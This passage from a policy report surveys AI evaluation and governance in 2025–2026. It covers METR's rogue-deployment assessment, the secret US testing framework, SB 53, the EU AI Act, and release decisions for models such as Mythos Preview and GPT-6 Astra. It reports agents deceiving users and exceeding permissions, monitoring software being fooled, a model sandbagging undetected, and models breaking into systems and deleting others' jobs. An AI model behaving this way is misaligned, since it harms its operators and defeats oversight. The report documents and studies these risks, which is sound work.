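Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not build this capacity, companies would exploit the gap to sell harmful products, surprises would push lawmakers to write rules in a hurry, and private interests would pay for measurement that suited them. Events in Washington in 2026 resemble the prediction about hurried rules. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new federal testing agreements as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. A month later, the president gave agencies 60 days to design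 a testing scheme.

The third prediction has come only partly true. METR, whose time horizons have become a standard measure, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and much of its work would be impossible without this.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

An evaluator usually needs a developer's permission to test a closed model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which let anyone download many of their models.

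Testing one model at release also misses what a company's agents do inside the company beforehand. In February and March 2026, METR therefore tried to assess the risk at whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used those models. METR could also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. The resulting Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on it.

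METR mainly asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

To judge the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

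The evidence on motive came mostly from incidents, some of which the companies reported privately. METR graded each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and by how much it had tried to hide. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. It gave little weight to standard tests of behavioural tendencies.

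To test what opportunity a misbehaving model would have, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as one. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read their notes and brainstorming. Current models have to do that kind of planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for them.

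METR found overall that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR considers this upper limit on the risk an advance on its earlier projects, which needed more caveats. But METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the limit would not hold for long. METR published the report seven weeks after the assessment ended, and at its latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by more than a third in that time.

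### Independence without a right of access

METR wrote a private report for each company before it published the joint one. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that each company could then approve which pieces of its private evidence METR disclosed. No company could veto the final text, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy group's post that urges Congress to require such assessments.

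This arrangement protects METR's conclusions better than it protects METR's readers. METR's staff weigh everything they have seen, so a company cannot change their conclusions by blocking publication of a document. Readers, however, see only the evidence that the companies cleared. Suppose an assessor finds six reassuring facts and four worrying ones, and the companies clear all the reassuring facts but only two of the worrying ones. The published evidence would favour the companies by three to one, when the full evidence favoured them by only three to two. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in the Frontier Risk Report, but METR's later study of Anthropic showed that heavy redaction does occur.

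A company can also decline the next assessment. METR refuses payment, which removes one kind of pressure, but it may still lose access to a developer's internal models if it offends the developer. It discloses its remaining conflicts of interest, which helps readers judge its work but does not secure its access. Because participation is voluntary, coverage is also limited. The report provides no evidence about xAI or the Chinese developers, which did not take part, and companies with worse controls have more reason to decline.

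According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. If a company withholds records, a financial auditor can refuse to approve its accounts, and investors and regulators will notice, whereas METR can only report that something was withheld, and no penalty follows. A public list of what each evaluator asked for and what each company refused would at least give companies a reputational reason to grant the requests.

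### Monitoring from outside

An evaluator that works without inside access can cover many more developers. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched a platform in late 2025 that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It scores each model's capability and safety, and publishes a risk index for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

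Concordia's first report found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The index is a composite score, so a 50% rise does not mean that the danger grew by half.

The comparisons between models are more useful. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but no safer. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions. These results include the effect of safeguards, so they can understate what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

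OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in Concordia's report. Less than a year later, models from both companies had broken into real computer systems during tests. The two findings are compatible because Concordia measured how public products responded to a fixed set of questions, while the break-ins involved agents working in test environments that an outside monitor could not have seen.

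### The British institute

AISI's access is closer to METR's than to Concordia's. Developers voluntarily share models with it and sometimes let it test them with safeguards off. AISI concentrates on the general-purpose models that people are most likely to use where mistakes have serious consequences. It also tests some open-source models.

AISI publishes many of its results, although it has described some of its laboratory studies only in outline. It has worked closely with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In September 2025 NIST reported that the two bodies had looked for security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. The companies described those improvements publicly.

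The two bodies' positions then diverged. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes AISI as the British government's main office for overseeing frontier AI. It argues that American testing has little influence on outcomes, even though American companies make the best models.

### Secret tests in the United States

CAISI's access has always depended on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. In May 2026, the government added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

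CAISI's standing was already weakening. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. Later in May, the Commerce Department deleted the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about press reports of that last decision. The letter, published by Budd's office as *CAISI Letter* (2026), points out that CAISI had documented security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, should have a role in testing, but he asked the officials to let CAISI continue its work and publish as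 much of it as possible.

President Trump had given the leading role to the security agencies on 2 June, in an executive order whose official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for:

- a classified set of tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities;
- a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director deciding which models pass it;
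- a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure;
- cooperation between developers and the government in choosing those partners.

NIST has only a consulting role in this part of the order. The order also rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

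Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the public learned much less. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The next day, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

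Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August, who spoke to Mills. They said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

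Two of these choices leave large gaps. The framework excludes open-weight models, although they trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months. An ability that the NSA examines in a closed model in January could therefore appear by summer, without any review, in a model anyone can download. The government also tests models when they are nearly finished, which tells it more about what customers will get, but by then the developer's own staff may have used the model for months.

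Attempts to obtain the document have produced little. The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News confirmed that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Days later the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus found that nearly everything of substance was blacked out, leaving little beyond the names of two officials involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Semafor reported that month that only a few people had seen the framework, and that pressure to release it had grown since the Hugging Face break-in.

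### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. It keeps developers from training on the test questions. An attacker could use a detailed account of how a model broke into a network as instructions. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. Companies may also share more information when they trust the government to keep it private.

These reasons apply much more to the contents of the tests than to the rules around them. An attacker gains little from knowing which kinds of company the framework covers, who may overrule the NSA's director, or how the government picks trusted partners. AISI's publications on its Zero Energy cyber range show how much a government can disclose safely. They reported the results and costs without giving instructions for an attack, and they let outsiders give the results less weight because of the configuration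 mistake. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified test, few people would be able to notice.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have staff working in secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The extra check would take time, and assessors bound by secrecy could not tell the public what they found, but it would reduce the risk of undetected mistakes without exposing the tests.

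Protect Democracy is more worried about abuse than about error. Early access to the strongest models is valuable, and officials who help choose the recipients by secret criteria could reward friends and punish critics. No public evidence shows that they have done so under the framework, but the concern has some basis, since Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

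The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme may miss major developers that decline to join. It also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Competitors that saw this may not feel free to refuse to join.

### What the law requires

California and the EU have made some monitoring compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, and a code of practice explains how developers can comply. Developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign the code.

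| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Those that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Testing | Developers assess catastrophic risk under their own published framework | Developers must evaluate models, including with simulated attacks; the code adds outside evaluators in most cases |
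| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; the code sets first deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Publication | The framework, and a report with each new model | Full reports go to the EU's AI Office; the code asks for public summaries where they help to reduce risk |
| Enforcement | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The European Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

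A developer with revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, whereas California's law includes no power to stop a release.

SB 53, however, requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This redaction rule is a workable compromise between secrecy and accountability, but it does not apply to the White House framework or METR's agreements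 with companies.

The state defines reportable incidents narrowly. They include, for example, loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody and happened during tests, so several may not have qualified. The public learned of the break-ins because the companies chose to disclose them.

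The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, reviewed California's SB 53 in November 2026. Its review, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons for them, and public bodies check those disclosures. The review considers this a critical first step, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But it finds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The state also has practical decisions to make, including how detailed companies' frameworks must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

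Since finishing their work on the review, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate how few people have the necessary expertise and how hard it is for a government to find experts with no ties to the companies they would check, though the moves do not discredit the review.

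Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
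- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders.

The third proposal would grant the most access, giving government staff a right to the kind of access METR's researchers have had only by invitation. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time, and evaluators would by then need much harder tests than those available when the bill passed.

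## How measurements have shaped release decisions

Officials and outside evaluators may test a model, but its developer usually decides who can use it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, varying only the size of the model. Developers now also vary who gets access and which abilities are available, so they can sell a model to the public with its hacking abilities blocked while letting a small group of companies use the same model without the block.

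### From internal use to open weights

| Option | Example | What the developer can still observe | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview | Everything staff and agents do with the model, if it keeps logs | Access, and most damage to its own systems |
| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | Use by a small number of known organisations | Access, one partner at a time |
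| Hosted service with some abilities blocked | Claude Fable 5 | Requests and account patterns, but not what users do with the answers | Access for any account or for everyone; it can also tighten the filters |
| General release with ordinary protections | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same, with fewer filters to flag misuse | The same, though many customers' products may depend on the model |
| Open weights | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Only what other people publish | Nothing |

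Banning a user from a hosted model does not undo harm, because an attacker keeps any working attack the model has already written. But the developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards quickly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 records that the company changed how one safeguard behaved within two days of the launch. If the model had been open-weight, anyone who had downloaded it could have kept the old version.

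### Why internal use is a form of deployment

Keeping a model inside the company is less cautious than it looks, because a developer's own agents often have access to more valuable systems than a customer's agents do. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview says the company used the model heavily for coding and generating data. One danger the report covers is that such a model could alter safety research results.

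Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos Preview would probably be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic's system card for the model reports a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test job, it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another version published internal technical material on a public website, which its user had not wanted.

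Anthropic says it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests could not imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the problems arose. Internal use revealed problems that a one-day review had missed, and Anthropic changed the training in response, but by then the problems had harmed its own live systems. An unreleased OpenAI model caused more serious harm in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

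### Claude Opus 4 and an unresolved biological test

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4, the policy required stronger protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold. It could not reach a conclusion about Opus 4, so it released the model with the stronger protections.

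Some of these protections guarded against misuse. Filters checked requests and answers as they passed through the system and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related material. According to Anthropic's safeguards plan, some users could get access without the filters. Other protections guarded against theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than two days to copy a 2-terabyte model, which gives security staff time to notice.

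Anthropic called the decision proactive and said it gave the company time to refine the protections before it needed them. But the wording of the policy suggests that the protections were required because a test remained unresolved.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them, but it went on to use the biological and chemical filters on all its recent frontier models. Almost a year later, the tests were not much more decisive. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could save experts substantial time, but it still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed a very similar threshold.

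The Opus 4 tests alone probably made little difference to Anthropic's decision to release the model with ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had begun preparing because it expected the risk to grow after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without any biological testing, Anthropic would have had much less reason to build the filters in time for the Opus 4 release. But once the filters were ready, only a clearly reassuring result for Opus 4 would have been a reason to leave them off.

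### ChatGPT agent and a precautionary label

Two months later, OpenAI was similarly unsure whether ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, had reached the High threshold in biology. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's system card says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the product to refuse dangerous requests and launched it with a system that flagged suspicious ones for experts to review. One OpenAI employee said that a release without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

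*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as an example for other developers. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* was more critical, noting that the model performed much like earlier ones such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had released o3 three months before without the High label. If the scores had hardly changed, they cannot by themselves explain why the label did. OpenAI may have reasoned that an agent could do more with the same knowledge, or that models had come too close to the threshold to keep assuming they were below it. The tests gave a rough measure of the models' capabilities, but OpenAI had to judge when to apply the label, and it could have applied it to o3.

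The label also committed OpenAI to security controls against theft. *ChatGPT Agent* objects that the company did not say whether it had these controls, and that the standard was too vague for an outsider to check. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary label in almost the same words, a sequence similar to the Opus 4 case.

Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution, and the burden was moderate. They had to build filters that inconvenienced some legitimate users, but they could still launch their products.

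### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber results

Test results had a much larger effect on the release decision for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. The standard cyber tests had become too easy to measure its abilities well. The model solved all 35 challenges in one set on every attempt. It scored 83% on a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

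Anthropic relied more on what Mythos Preview could do with real products. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, using four different bugs, in a later test that was based on those flaws but left out some of the browser's defences. It also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could often write attacks that exploited them.

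Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. After using up to $100 million in free credits, partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic monitored partners for misuse but did not block their requests, because defenders also need to write attacks to test their systems. The safety of the arrangement therefore depended on which partners Anthropic chose.

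A footnote in the system card says that the decision against a general release did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Nothing in the policy would have stopped a general release. To Anthropic's credit, its staff acted on a danger that the policy did not cover, but outsiders cannot use the policy to predict what the company will do about the next such danger.

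Anthropic imposed the restriction mainly to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026) quotes the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. The publicity also hurt Anthropic politically. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that some of the president's allies blamed Anthropic for the government's closer scrutiny of AI. One of them, the investor David Sacks, complained that the company's chief executive had in effect told Washington that he had built a cyber weapon.

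Without the cyber results, Anthropic would probably have released the model generally, as it had Opus 4.6. It judged overall catastrophic risk to be low, and said the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would have stayed low even with a general release.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

In summer 2025 OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that in July OpenAI postponed the model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once released. According to Samaa TV, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2, which reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, on the day OpenAI announced the delay.

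Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might after downloading the model. The copy stayed below the High threshold in both fields, and OpenAI found that it was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

A High result should have stopped the release, because the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at that level would not have remained in place once people downloaded the model. The measurement could therefore have changed the decision, but the model passed, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld it after a failure. OpenAI also couldn't learn much from what happened after the release, because people run the model on their own computers.

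### GPT-6 Astra and a threshold that caused a delay

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the clearest case of a written threshold slowing a release. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

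By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material was in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

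OpenAI released Astra two days later, having concluded that its safeguards were strong enough. In jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve, OpenAI also depends on filters and account checks to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

Another safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and can stop a task. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI says that these findings come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often overall. The release still relied partly on this weakened safeguard.

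The threshold probably delayed OpenAI by a few weeks, but it was not the only cause. The company had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, and it would have had reason to tighten its security whatever Astra scored.

### What weakens the link between measurement and decision

Competition gives developers a reason to avoid delays, and testing time is easy to cut. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had begun to give some testers days for work that used to take weeks or months. It lists testing times of more than six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and less than a week for o3 in 2025. An outside group that assessed Mythos Preview's research skills had too little time to run many experiments, so its results probably understate those skills.

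Anthropic says that, late in its work on Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how well it could monitor the model's reasoning. In the first weeks of internal use, staff also claimed several times that the model had produced a major research result on its own, but each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than they had thought, or different.

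Companies can also change a rule as their models approach its threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed a particular level of protection. That month, it replaced this requirement with a broader assessment of overall risk and began to use Mythos Preview internally. The company has a reasonable case for the change, because the model saturated many of the concrete tests that a yes-or-no rule would depend on. The timing does not show that Mythos Preview prompted the change. But when a company rewrites a rule just before a large jump in ability, outsiders cannot tell whether the old rule would have stopped a release.

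Withholding a model achieves less when equivalent open-weight models are available. If AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, they would have matched it between August and November 2026. Restricting access could then have given defenders only a few extra months, which would be useful if they repaired their software in that time. The argument is also partly circular, because equivalent open-weight models are available only if some developer decided to release them.

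### How access widened and closed

| Date (2026) | Who had access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| Early June | About 200 partners in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, with some abilities blocked (Fable 5); partners, with fewer restrictions (Mythos 5) |
| Mid-June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
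| 26 June | A small group of defenders and infrastructure companies (Mythos 5) |
| 1 September | The public (Fable 5.1); vetted partners (Mythos 5.1) |

The figures for early June come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos's abilities had not become less dangerous. In recent tests, it needed only 31 minutes to write an attack for a disclosed flaw in Windows, far less time than most organisations take to install a patch.

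Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. When Fable 5's filters detect a risky request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to its launch post, Anthropic deliberately made the filters too strict, so they sometimes block harmless requests. In the system card, Anthropic described the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

The US government doubted this within days. *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns* (Sekulich, 2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure it complied. Anthropic said the government had given no specifics, but it understood that officials believed they had found a way around the safeguards. No published measurement supported the order, so outsiders cannot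 judge whether it was justified.

Two weeks later the government let a small group use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but kept its restrictions on Fable 5. That decision makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than the filters. On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called the limit temporary and objected to making it the normal process.

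By September a stronger successor to Fable 5 was on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic had adjusted its safety measures, and that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic described both new models as its strongest yet in cyber ability, so it had widened public access because of the safeguards, despite the test scores.

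OpenAI widened access to Astra much faster. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). That gave businesses enough time to find some flaws but probably not to repair many. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to offer them to more defenders later.

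On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two behavioural tests, which measured whether it stayed within what users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI based the decision on how the model tended to behave rather than on a dangerous capability. Being strict was also easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and by November it had a better-behaved successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.
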